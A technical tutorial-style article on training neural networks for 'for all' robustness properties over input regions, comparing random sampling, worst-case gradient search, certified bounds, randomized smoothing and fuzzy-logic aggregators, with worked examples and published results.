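# Training neural networks on "for all" properties over continuous input regions: sampling, min and max, worst-case search and their failures

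## From a universal statement to a training loss

A neural network learns from examples, but many requirements on its behavior concern every input in some region. An image classifier should give the same answer after any small change to the pixels. A collision-avoidance network for aircraft should not advise "clear of conflict" at any sensor reading that puts the other aircraft dangerously close. These are universal properties, meaning that a condition on the network's output must hold at every input in a stated region. A continuous region contains infinitely many points, but a training loss can use only finitely many, so training needs a computable substitute for "for all".

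Ordinary training does not by itself produce such properties. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021), Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues trained small image classifiers in the standard way and then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for a whole region of inputs. The verifier proved that small changes to the image leave the class unchanged for 1.5% of the test images of clothing and 0.5% of those of road signs.

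### Networks, losses and input balls

A network is a function f that takes a vector x of numbers, such as the 784 pixel values of a 28 × 28 image, and returns another vector. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. A classifier outputs one score, or logit, per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A loss L turns the network's output and the desired output into a single penalty. For classification this is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights lists how fast the penalty changes as each weight changes, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against it. The gradient with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed, points towards inputs on which the network does worse.

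Most of the literature takes as its region a ball around a data point x̂:

B(x̂, ε) = { x : ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε }

The norm ‖·‖ measures distance. Under the max norm, which measures the largest change in any coordinate, the ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both the norm and the radius as part of the robustness specification. The Euclidean ball of radius ε fits inside the cube, but for a 784-pixel image the cube's corners are at Euclidean distance 28ε from the centre, so a proof for the Euclidean ball leaves nearly all of the cube unchecked. The region need not be a ball around a data point. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) uses boxes with separate lower and upper limits for each input, which suit controllers whose inputs are speeds, distances and angles. The definitions below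 also apply to such boxes.

Two properties recur. In the first, the output moves by at most δ:

for all x in B(x̂, ε): ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

In the second, the correct class y keeps the highest score:

for all x in B(x̂, ε): f_y(x) ≥ f_i(x) for every other class i

The first property, bounded output movement, doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a network that returns the same output everywhere satisfies it perfectly. The second requires correctness as well as stability. The first implies the second if the correct class leads every other class by at least 2δ at x̂. Since no score moves by more than δ, the correct class's score can fall by at most δ while another rises by at most δ, so no other class can overtake it. Without that lead, the first property does not guarantee the second. Casadio and colleagues trained a clothing classifier for bounded output movement, and the verifier proved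 that property for 65.8% of test images but the class property for only 2.0%.

### The violation score and the two-level objective

To train on a property one needs a number that measures how badly it fails. The violation score v(x) is a real number that is positive exactly when the property fails at x. For the two properties above, suitable scores are

v(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ

v(x) = max over i ≠ y of ( f_i(x) − f_y(x) )

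The second is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the right one, with a tie counting as satisfaction. Casadio and colleagues point out that the operation "return the class with the highest score" jumps from one class to another and has no useful derivative. The logic-based training system DL2 therefore used a substitute property, which requires the probability of the correct class to exceed a threshold such as 0.52. Score differences need no such substitute because they change continuously with the weights.

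The universal statement now becomes a statement about one number:

v(x) ≤ 0 for all x in B(x̂, ε) exactly when max over x in B(x̂, ε) of v(x) ≤ 0

The greatest value of v on the ball is at most 0 exactly when v(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the ball. This maximum exists because the ball is closed and bounded and v is continuous, as it is for the standard kinds of network. Only the sign of the maximum matters for whether the property is true, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes for the class property. Computing the maximum exactly is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method can grow very rapidly with the size of the problem.

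Training then has two levels. The outer level minimises over weights and the inner level maximises over inputs:

minimise over θ the average over data (x̂, y) of [ L(f(x̂), y) + λ · max over x in B(x̂, ε) of v(x) ]

The first term, the data loss, rewards accuracy at the training examples. The second penalises the worst violation near them, and λ sets the balance between the two. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, choosing λ so that the two terms have gradients of comparable size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made a version without the separate data term the standard formulation of robust training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Its inner problem maximises the classification loss itself. They interpret the inner problem as an attacker looking for a bad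 input, and the outer problem as a trainer repairing the network against the worst input the attacker finds.

Even with an exact inner maximum, a low value of this objective does not establish the property everywhere, because the outer level takes an average and very negative values of v can offset positive ones. For example, two data points with worst scores of 0.5 and −2 average to −0.75, although the property fails around the first. A clipped loss, max(v, 0), prevents this cancellation because it is zero wherever the property holds. But it is also flat there, so it provides no gradient.

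Some papers use min where this objective has max, because their scores measure how true a property is rather than how badly it is violated. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) arranges all scores so that higher means truer. In Gödel logic, for instance, 1 is true and 0 is false, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "for all" takes its value from the point with the lowest score. In Flinkow and colleagues' linear logic, lower means truer, "and" in its exact form is max, "or" is min, and a formula holds exactly when its score is at most 0. If v is the violation score, the minimum of −v is minus the maximum of v, so the two conventions describe the same worst point. Mixing them is an error, however. The minimum of a violation score is at most 0 as soon as the property holds at a single point of the ball, so writing min by mistake replaces "for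 all" with "for some". Here scores always measure violation, and "for all" is always a maximum.

### A linear example

A case small enough to solve by hand makes these quantities concrete. Let the inputs range over the cube [−1,1]^d, which is the max-norm ball of radius 1 around the origin, and let

v(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d)/d − 0.5

One example is a network with two classes. The score of the correct class is a constant b, currently 0.5, and the score of the wrong class is the mean of the coordinates. The property fails because v, the wrong score minus the correct score, is 0.5 at the corner where every coordinate is 1, its maximum over the cube. At the centre v is −0.5, and at the opposite corner it is −1.5, which is the value that taking the min by mistake would give.

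The only trainable weight is b, and the inner maximum is 1 − b, so the property holds once b reaches 1. The derivative of this maximum with respect to b is −1, so each step of exact training increases b. The partial derivative of v with respect to each input coordinate is 1/d everywhere.

### What a verifier returns

A verifier takes a network, a region and a property, usually with a time limit. It returns a proof that the property holds throughout the region, a counterexample, or an inconclusive result. In the annual verification competition, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers check each counterexample by running the network on it. Points with v extremely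 close to 0 cause trouble even in this check, because two programs can round the same network's output differently and put v on opposite sides of 0. On the linear example, a verifier would return the all-ones corner or some point near it.

The meaning of "certification" varies between communities. In *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), it means that the classifier comes with a program that takes an input and returns a radius within which the classifier's answer is safe, without an external verifier. Below, a certified bound is a computed number guaranteed to be at least as large as the greatest violation in the region.

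A property can be checked by sampling, attack or verification, and each method gives a pass rate. The sample pass rate is the share of test inputs for which random samples from the ball reveal no violation. The attack pass rate is the share for which a deliberate search for the worst point finds no violation, and the verified rate is the share for which a verifier proves the property. A sound verifier cannot prove a property that has a counterexample, so the verified rate cannot exceed either of the others when all three cover the same inputs. Either of the other two can be higher, because random sampling can find a violation that the search misses. A property that the verifier fails to prove may still be true. In one of Flinkow and colleagues' experiments on clothing images, with a limit of 30 seconds per question, the verifier left an average of 36.6% of cases undecided for networks trained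 with DL2.

### Four replacements for the maximum

The oldest replacement for the maximum is the mean score of points drawn at random from the ball. This mean cannot exceed the true maximum and usually lies far below it. In the linear example, the average of v over the whole cube is −0.5, which suggests that the property holds comfortably, but the maximum is 0.5. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, trace this kind of training back to 1992 and judge that it does not make classifiers robust enough to small perturbations. The chance that any sample lands in the violating region depends on the region's volume, which in the example is a quarter of the cube for d = 1, an eighth for d = 2, and less with each further dimension.

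An aggregator can give more weight to the samples with bad scores. The simplest way is to take the largest sampled score, which also lies at or below the true maximum. A continuous range of aggregators lies between the mean and the maximum. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair et al., 2021) raises non-negative losses to a power q, averages them, and takes the q-th root, which gives the mean at q = 1 and approaches the largest sampled loss as q grows. Log-sum-exp does something similar with exponentials, using a hardness p in place of q. The result never exceeds the largest sampled score if the formula averages the exponentials, but always exceeds it if the formula adds them, as in (1/p) log(e^{pa} + e^{pb}), by up to (log n)/p for n scores. With the sum, two points that both satisfy the property with score −0.1 combine, at p = 5, to about +0.04, which is a false alarm.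 A summed log-sum-exp over samples can therefore lie above or below the true maximum.

Some researchers do not regard a value below the maximum as a defect. Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training sacrifices too much accuracy to handle a few rare perturbations, and they require only that violations fill no more than a fraction ρ of the ball. Rice and colleagues suspect that people want robustness somewhere between the average and worst case. Allowing some violations is reasonable for random noise, but it changes the property. With ρ = 0.2, the linear example fails for d = 1 and passes for d = 2, although the all-ones corner violates the original property in both cases. That corner still matters if an attacker chooses the input or the rule admits no exceptions.

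Worst-case search starts at a point in the ball and follows the gradient of v with respect to the input to increase v, while keeping the input inside the ball. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The final point is in the ball, so its score is again at most the true maximum, and equals it when the search succeeds. On adversarially trained networks, the final scores tend to be much closer to the maximum than those of random points. However, a search that ends with v ≤ 0 does not prove that the property holds, since v may be positive elsewhere in the ball.

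A certified bound is a number U that is at least as large as the maximum. To compute it, the program pushes the whole region through the network layer by layer and keeps track of a set that is sure to contain every possible output. If U ≤ 0, the property holds everywhere in the region. If U > 0, the property may still hold, because the containing set is usually larger than the set of actual outputs, so the bound cannot refute the property. Sampling or search can refute it by finding a point that violates it, but neither can prove that it holds.

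Recent training methods often combine the lower and upper estimates of the worst-case loss. One that Kaulen and colleagues examine uses α times a loss computed from certified bounds plus (1 − α) times the loss at an attacked point. This mixture is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls such objectives unsound approximations of the worst-case loss. A verifier therefore has to prove the property after training. Researchers still use these objectives because they work, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) cites a finding that being able to adjust the loss between the lower and upper estimates is crucial for the best performance.

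### Missed violations and bad gradients

A replacement for the true maximum can have the wrong value or the wrong gradient. An error in value can hide a violation, because the computed number is at most 0 while the true maximum is positive. The gradient may be absent, so that the parameters don't change, or misleading, so that the next step makes the worst case worse.

Either failure can occur without the other, as the linear example shows. The average of v over the cube is −0.5, which misses the violation, but its derivative with respect to b is −1, the same as that of the true maximum, so training on it would push b in the right direction. The derivatives happen to match because b affects all inputs equally. A score that is 1 where the property fails and 0 where it holds has the opposite problem. At the all-ones corner it is correctly 1, but it stays at 1 under small changes in b or the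 input, so it gives training no direction.

The clipped loss can cause both problems at once. At the centre of the cube and at all nearby points, max(v, 0) is zero, so a search that starts there has no gradient to follow towards the corner. It stops with a score of 0, and the weight b receives no gradient either. Flinkow and colleagues make the same point about DL2 and fuzzy logics, where the gradient vanishes as soon as the constraint is satisfied, but the inner search needs a gradient there to find nearby violations.

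The training gradient can be misleading when the inner search stops at the wrong place. By Danskin's theorem, under suitable conditions, one can differentiate the maximum with respect to the weights by finding a true maximising input, holding it fixed, and differentiating the score there. Suppose a ball contains two peaks, with scores w and 1 − w, and the weight w is currently 0.2. The true maximum is 0.8, at the second peak, so training should increase w. If the search settles on the first peak, it finds a score of 0.2 and the resulting update decreases w, which raises the second peak. Both peaks violate the property, so the pass rate is unaffected by which one the search finds, but the update is wrong. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), practitioners generally stop the inner search after a few steps, which exposes ordinary training to this risk.

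## What random sampling can and cannot establish

Random sampling is the cheapest replacement for "for all", because each check costs one run of the network. What a set of violation-free samples establishes depends on the share ρ of the region in which the property fails. A uniform sample misses the violations with probability 1 − ρ, so N independent samples all miss them with probability

(1 − ρ)^N ≤ e^(−ρN)

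This is at most β whenever

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ρ

If violations fill a fraction ρ = 1% of the ball, the probability that N = 300 independent, uniform samples all miss them is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. So if none of the 300 samples is a violation, we can conclude with 95% confidence that violations fill less than 1% of the ball. For 99.9% confidence, 691 samples are enough. Lowering ρ to one in a million takes about 3 million samples, even at 95% confidence.

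The confidence applies to one ball at a time. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images, each with violations in exactly 1% of its ball. If we draw 300 random samples from each ball, about 490 of the balls will show no violations. The samples must also be independent of the network, since a network can fit the specific points it trained on.

The formula does not depend on the dimension or the kind of network, so it applies to any model we can run. But it bounds only the volume of the violations. If v is continuous and positive at one point, it is also positive in a small neighbourhood of that point, so ρ > 0 whenever the property fails. However, ρ can be arbitrarily small, and no finite number of samples without violations can distinguish a tiny ρ from zero.

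### The linear example in 2, 5 and 784 dimensions

In the linear example, where v is the mean of the coordinates minus 0.5, the greatest violation is 0.5 for every d, but the share of the cube that violates the property shrinks quickly as d grows. For d = 2, the violating region is a triangle with corners (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Its area is 1/2 and the square's is 4, so ρ = 1/8, and 24 samples are enough to find a violation with 95% confidence. For d = 5, the exact share is 13/512, about 2.5%, and 118 samples are enough.

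For large d, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit. It bounds the chance that the average of independent, bounded random numbers lies far from its expected value. Here each coordinate lies in an interval of length 2 and has expected value 0, so

P(mean ≥ 0.5) ≤ exp(−2d · 0.5² / 2²) = exp(−d/8)

With 784 inputs, this bound is e^(−98), about 3 in 10^43, so a 95% chance of finding a violation would take more than 10^43 samples. Chernoff's bound, which uses the exact distribution of each coordinate, puts the true probability below 10^(−139).

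Drawing new samples at every training step does not make the method reliable. A run that draws 100 points around each of 60,000 images in each of 100 passes draws 600 million points. If every ball looked like the example, the chance that even one point violates the property would be below 10^(−33). Redrawing helps when ρ is moderate. For example, 10 samples a step for 10,000 steps will hit a region with ρ = 0.0001 about ten times, though each hit affects only the step in which it occurs.

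If no sample violates the property, the clipped loss averaged over the samples has zero gradient. Each violating sample contributes a derivative of −1 with respect to the weight b, the same as for the exact maximum, and the other samples contribute 0. Over many redraws, the derivative of the averaged loss is −ρ on average, where ρ is the probability that a sample violates the property. So sampling slows the repair by a factor of 1/ρ, which is 8 for d = 2 and more than 10^42 for d = 784.

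The factor also grows during training, because each repair shrinks the violating region. For d = 2 and b between 0.5 and 1, the violating share is (1 − b)²/2. With a step size of 0.01, exact training raises b from 0.5 to 1 in 50 steps. In the same 50 steps, the averaged clipped loss raises b only to about 0.56. It takes about 19,600 steps to reach 0.99 and never reaches 1. If no sample violates the property, a smooth aggregate of the samples cannot reveal a violation elsewhere in the region.

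### Covering the region with a grid

Checking v at finitely many points can prove a universal property if something limits how fast v changes between them. A Lipschitz constant K does this by guaranteeing that |v(x) − v(z)| ≤ K‖x − z‖ for all x and z in the region, where ‖·‖ is the max norm. If the region is a cube with sides of length 2ε, dividing each side into m equal parts gives m^d small cubes, and every point lies within ε/m of the centre of one of them. So if v ≤ −Kε/m at every centre, then v ≤ 0 everywhere in the region.

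Suppose ε = 1, K = 1 and v never exceeds −0.1, so the property holds with a margin. Then ten divisions per side are enough. With 5 inputs, the grid has 100,000 points, which a computer can check quickly. With 784 inputs, it has 10^784 points, and even two divisions per side would give more than 10^236.

The linear example needs only one point, the centre, if the constant is exact. Its K is 1 in the max norm, so v at the centre plus 1 is the true maximum. A loose constant requires many more points. If training has raised b to 1.1, the property holds with a margin of 0.1, but if the best available bound on K is 10, the proof takes 90 divisions per side, or 5.9 billion points for d = 5. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, observe that global Lipschitz bounds tend to be very loose for expressive networks, and that computing the local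 constant near one input is intractable in general.

A Lipschitz constant also converts a limit on volume into a limit on the worst score. If the greatest violation is M, then v is positive at every point of the cube within M/K of the worst point, and these points fill at least (M/(2Kε))^d of the cube. If violations fill at most ρ, it follows that

M ≤ 2Kε · ρ^(1/d)

With ε = K = 1 and the 1% bound from 300 clean samples, the worst violation is at most 0.80 for d = 5 and at most 1.988 for d = 784. A single clean sample gives a limit of 2 in any dimension, because no two points of the cube are more than 2 apart. For d = 784, the other 299 samples therefore lower the limit by about half a percent.

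### The gap between random and worst-case noise

The same effect appears in the distance an input must move before its class changes. If an input lies at distance r from a flat decision boundary, the shortest route to the boundary is perpendicular to it. A random direction at angle φ to that route reaches the boundary after a distance r/|cos φ|. In d dimensions, the squared cosines of the angles between a direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/d over random directions, and |cos φ| is typically about 1/√d. Random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the worst perturbation to change the class.

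In the linear example with d = 784, the nearest point of the boundary has every coordinate equal to 0.5 and lies at Euclidean distance 14 from the centre. A typical uniform sample from the cube lies farther out, at distance 16, but does not cross the boundary because the boundary in that direction is typically about 390 from the centre.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a more general version in which an attacker searches for the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d input dimensions. The perturbation needed to change the classifier's output is then about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in the full space. If m is 1% of d, it is only ten times as long, which may still be imperceptible in an image. For linear classifiers, the constants in the theorem are close to 1 when m is at least 250, and looser for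 a single random direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example of a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs that tolerates uniform random noise at least 15 times as large as the worst-case perturbation.

For curved boundaries, the theorem requires very low curvature. With 784 inputs and a single random direction, a ball of radius at least 3,920 times r must be able to touch every point of the boundary, from either side, without crossing it. The proof therefore does not cover every network, but Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates were very accurate for several state-of-the-art image networks. Resistance to random noise is therefore only weak evidence of resistance to an attacker, and this evidence gets weaker as the number of inputs grows.

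### Steering samples towards violations

Uniform sampling spends nearly all its draws on points that satisfy the property by a wide margin. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) instead uses adaptive multi-level splitting, a method from rare-event statistics. It starts with 10,000 random points, keeps the 10% with the highest violation scores, and copies these until there are 10,000 again. The lowest score kept becomes the cut-off, and each copy takes a random walk that rejects any step to a score below it. The method repeats these steps, raising the cut-off each round until it reaches zero. The product of the surviving fractions estimates ρ, the probability of a violation, so a probability of 10^(−43) takes about 43 rounds instead of 10^43 samples.

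One test of splitting used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of 500 properties fail. Plain sampling with 10 billion points per property missed 8 of the 172. The sample-size formula predicts such misses when violations fill less than a few parts in 10 billion of the input region. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, typically in 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Splitting also ran on an image classifier with about 2 million weights.

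The method needs a stopping rule because the cut-off never reaches zero if the property holds. Once its estimate falls below a chosen threshold, it stops and reports the probability as zero. In one experiment the threshold was e^(−250), roughly 10^(−109). With that threshold, even an accurate estimate would lead the method to report no violation in the linear example with 784 inputs, where the true share of violating inputs is below 10^(−139). Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend the method for inputs that arise by chance, not ones chosen by an effective adversary.

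Steering can also take place during training. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, replace the maximum over points by a maximum over probability distributions on the ball. For each distribution they take the average loss of points drawn from it. No such average can exceed the greatest loss, but a distribution concentrated near the worst point comes as close to it as one likes. Under a limit on how concentrated the distribution may be, they show that the best one has density proportional to

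max(loss(x) − μ, 0)

for some cut-off μ. Points with a loss below μ get no weight, and as the limit relaxes, μ rises towards the greatest loss. Uniform noise is another distribution in the same family of methods, but a poor choice.

Since μ is unknown in practice, they set it to zero and sample points with probability proportional to the loss, using Langevin steps. Each step moves the point uphill along the gradient of the logarithm of the loss, adds random noise and returns the point to the ball if it has left. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the resulting network classified 50.1% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack and 85.0% without an attack. Ordinary PGD training gave 48.1% and 83.8%.

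The linear example suggests that the method finds violations mainly through its gradient steps. If the loss is v + 1.5, which is zero at the safest corner, exact sampling in proportion to this loss would raise the average score for d = 784 from −0.5 to only −0.4996, and would at most double the tiny chance of a violation. The gradient steps move every coordinate towards the violating corner, as PGD does. Without the noise, the method is PGD, so it has the weaknesses of a gradient search.

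### Certifying an averaged classifier

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that a statement about volume is enough. Given a base network f, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input. In the case of two classes, suppose that f returns class A with probability p on noisy copies of x. Moving x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The probability of A falls most if f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and even then it is still

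Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This exceeds one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), so g cannot change its answer within that Euclidean radius. Cohen and colleagues prove this and show that no larger radius follows from the class probabilities alone.

If p is 99%, the certified radius is 2.3σ, and the certificate for g covers every point within it. The base network, with a 1% error rate under noise, could still make an error right next to x. Because the certificate is based on random samples, it has a small chance of being wrong. If all n samples agree, the lower limit on p at error rate β is β^(1/n), which is the sample-size formula solved for 1 − ρ. The radius grows slowly with n. Certifying 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 samples, even if they all agree.

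On ImageNet, photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unmodified images. Each certificate took 110 seconds. At radius 3 the best certified accuracy was 12%. The smoothed classifier g also takes more computation than the base classifier f, because each prediction needs many noisy copies of the input. With 100 copies, the ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction and declined to answer 12% of the time.

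With ordinary Gaussian noise, the certificate covers a Euclidean ball, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes. Other shapes require other noise. A ball centred on a max-norm cube covers it only if the radius reaches the corners. The linear example is a useful check because smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged. At the centre of the cube, the certified radius can approach the true distance to the decision boundary, 14, but never exceed it. The corners are 28 away, so smoothing correctly fails to certify the cube. For a nonlinear network, f and g differ, so the certificate for g proves nothing about f.

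### Whether "all but a share ρ" is the better target

Sampling is much better suited to a requirement that allows a share ρ of violations. Robey and colleagues (2022) argue for such requirements on statistical grounds. For two classes of Gaussian data, they compare the best error rate under perturbation with the best ordinary error rate. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ > 0, but does not vanish for ρ = 0. They also construct learning problems in which meeting the exact requirement takes arbitrarily many more training examples than meeting the tolerant one.

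The linear example shows that a requirement with a fixed tolerance is easier to meet in high dimensions because it becomes much weaker than the universal property. With ρ = 1% and one input, b must reach 0.98. With 784 inputs, the mean of the coordinates exceeds 0.05 in less than 1% of the cube, so b = 0.05 is enough, whereas the universal property still requires b = 1.

To train for the tolerant target, Robey and colleagues minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share ρ of the losses. If the average of v over its worst 1% is at most 0, then v can be positive on at most 1% of the ball. Their method estimates this average from random samples, and on average it takes about 1/ρ samples to get one from the tail. On CIFAR-10, 88.6% of test images met the target at ρ = 1% after training with their method, compared with 82.3% after PGD training. Under a PGD attack,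 however, their method's accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for PGD training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, object that worst-case training already largely achieves the tolerant target. They compared 229 networks on seven datasets and found that worst-case training generally improved robustness to random noise as well, while training on noise did little against attacks. They also question the scoring in the 2022 code because it includes images that the network misclassifies even without noise, which their own score excludes.

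The share of robust images depends heavily on whether it is computed over all test images or only those the network classifies correctly. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for one type of network. The third column is the product of the first two. It gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and still classifies correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations. The last column is accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based search.

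| Training method | Correct without noise | Of these, pass at ρ = 1% | Pass, share of all images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0.02% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 49.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 47.4% |

PGD training beats training on uniform noise by three points in tolerance to random perturbations among correctly classified images, but loses by seven points among all images, because it misclassifies more of them to begin with. So the claim that worst-case training also provides this tolerance holds only if one sets aside the lost accuracy. The other half of the objection is stronger, because on either count networks trained on noise nearly always withstand random perturbations but almost never withstand an attack. PGD training also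 holds up better when the noise exceeds the training radius. At about four times that radius, correctly classified images kept their class on 94.9% of random perturbations after PGD training, against 70.5% after noise training.

AT-PR, a 2025 method in the same comparison, runs several PGD searches and trains on the violating point with the largest surrounding region of violations. It recovers some of the lost accuracy and keeps most of the resistance to attack, but takes 160 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 seconds for PGD training.

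The newest successor, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), moves back towards average-case training. It draws adversarial points with Langevin steps, then gives the points with the highest losses less weight. On CIFAR-10, the share of random perturbations classified correctly at the largest noise level rose from 77.0% with PGD training to 80.6%, while accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. In theory, the weights exactly cancel the preference for adversarial points, so with enough samples per image the gradient becomes that of ordinary training on Gaussian noise. The practical version draws one point per image and uses much milder weights. At the suggested setting, a difference of 5 in the loss changes the weight by only half a percent. Without the weights, accuracy under random noise was still 79.8%, so most of the gain on this network came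 from how the method draws its points.

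## Gradients of min, max and their smooth substitutes

Once training has drawn N points from the ball, it must combine their scores v₁, …, v_N into one number A. By the chain rule, the gradient of A with respect to the network's weights θ is

w₁∇v₁ + … + w_N∇v_N, where w_i = ∂A/∂v_i

The aggregator determines how much each point counts in the next training step and whether A is positive when a sampled point violates the property. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) points out that, with any aggregator, replacing a quantifier with a batch loses soundness, because different batches give the same formula different truth values.

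Fuzzy logic operators combine degrees of truth t, from 0 to 1, instead of violation scores. The error e = 1 − t measures how far a statement is from true, and "for all" over N points is an "and" of N statements, one per point.

### The worst point alone

The exact aggregator is the largest violation score or, in Gödel's fuzzy logic, the smallest degree of truth. It gives the worst point a weight of 1 and every other point a weight of 0. Van Krieken and colleagues call such a function single-passing and prove that any composition of single-passing functions is also single-passing. A long formula built only from min and max therefore gives a training signal to at most one input, although the computer has to evaluate every input to find that one.

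They also object that the minimum handles exceptions badly. Suppose the rule is that all ravens are black, and someone has thrown red paint over one raven. If the network correctly reports a red raven, the minimum's whole gradient pushes against that correct answer. This matters for rules of thumb, but a robustness property has no exceptions, so the worst sampled point is the right one to fix. Although max wastefully ignores the other points, it gives the exact worst score of the batch and, unless two points tie, that score's exact gradient.

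Min and max cause more trouble in formulas that mix "and" with "or". Take "(a or b) and (not a or c)" with truth values a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. Its value is the smaller of max(a, b) = 0.4 and max(1 − a, c) = 0.6, so gradient ascent raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the second part is smaller, so gradient ascent lowers a again. The search gets stuck near a = 0.5, although a = c = 1 would make the formula fully true. From random starting values, gradient ascent found a fully true solution in 88.8% of runs.

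### Operators that lose the gradient

The Łukasiewicz operator adds up the errors and subtracts the total from 1, with a floor at zero:

max(t₁ + … + t_N − (N − 1), 0)

Every point has weight 1 while the total error is below 1, and weight 0 once it exceeds 1. For N points, there is a gradient only if the average truth exceeds 1 − 1/N. With 100 points that threshold is 0.99, so a batch in which every point has truth 0.98 has value 0 and no gradient. If all combinations of truth values are equally likely, the share with a gradient is 1/N!, or about one in 3.6 million for ten points.

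Yager's operator has an adjustable exponent p:

max(1 − E, 0), where E = (e₁^p + … + e_N^p)^(1/p)

It equals the Łukasiewicz operator at p = 1 and approaches the minimum as p grows. While E is below 1, the derivative with respect to t_i is (e_i/E)^(p−1), so for p > 1 the worse points count more. Above 1 the gradient is zero. For p = 2, the share of combinations with a gradient is the volume of the part of an N-dimensional unit ball where all coordinates are positive:

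π^(N/2) / (2^N · Γ(N/2 + 1))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The share is 79% for two points, 0.25% for ten and about 10^(−70) for 100. Van Krieken and colleagues print Γ(N/2 + 1/2), which would give 89% for two points, but the region is a quarter of a unit disc and has area π/4, or about 79%. The nilpotent minimum equals the minimum if the two lowest truth values add up to more than 1, and is zero otherwise. It has a nonzero gradient on a share 1/2^(N−1) of the possible combinations of truth values.

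A trained network does not produce all combinations equally often, and most of its points may be nearly true. But a single completely false point has error 1, so any other error in the batch pushes E above 1. The Łukasiewicz and Yager operators then lose their gradient, even though there is a serious violation to repair.

The product t₁ · … · t_N of the truth values has no cut-off, and each point's weight in the gradient is the product of the other truth values. With 100 points at 0.9, the value is 0.9^100, about 0.00003, and each weight is about the same. A bad point gets less gradient when other points are bad too, and if two points have truth 0, every weight is 0.

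Taking the logarithm fixes this. The sum of log t_i gives point i the weight 1/t_i, whatever the other values are, and its negative is the cross-entropy loss with "true" as the correct label. Van Krieken and colleagues consider it one of the most promising choices. However, its values are no longer degrees of truth, so it works only for the outermost "for all" in a formula. Many good points can also outweigh a bad one. A point at 0.1 has weight 10 and a point at 0.9 only about 1.1, but 99 points at 0.9 have a combined weight of 110. If the good and bad points require different changes to the network, the good ones can dominate.

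### The p-mean error

Dividing Yager's sum by N makes the cut-off unnecessary. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, use this form for "for all" in their system for training networks on logical formulas. The truth value is 1 − E_p, where

E_p = ((e₁^p + … + e_N^p)/N)^(1/p)

and the weight of point i is (1/N)(e_i/E_p)^(p−1). At p = 1 this is the plain mean, with weight 1/N for every point. As p grows, E_p approaches the largest error, but slowly. If one of 100 points is completely false and the rest are perfect, E_p is 100^(−1/p), which is 0.01 at p = 1, 0.1 at p = 2 and 0.63 at p = 10. Badreddine and colleagues treat p as part of a formula's meaning, with a low value closer to "for some" than to "for all".

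The formula has a numerical problem when all errors tend to 0, which has been described as an exploding gradient. One factor of the derivative, (e₁^p + … + e_N^p)^(1/p − 1), tends to infinity, while another, e_i^(p−1), tends to 0. The weight never exceeds N^(−1/p), because e_i/E_p is at most N^(1/p). But when every error is exactly 0, a program that computes the factors separately multiplies infinity by zero, and the undefined result can corrupt the whole update.

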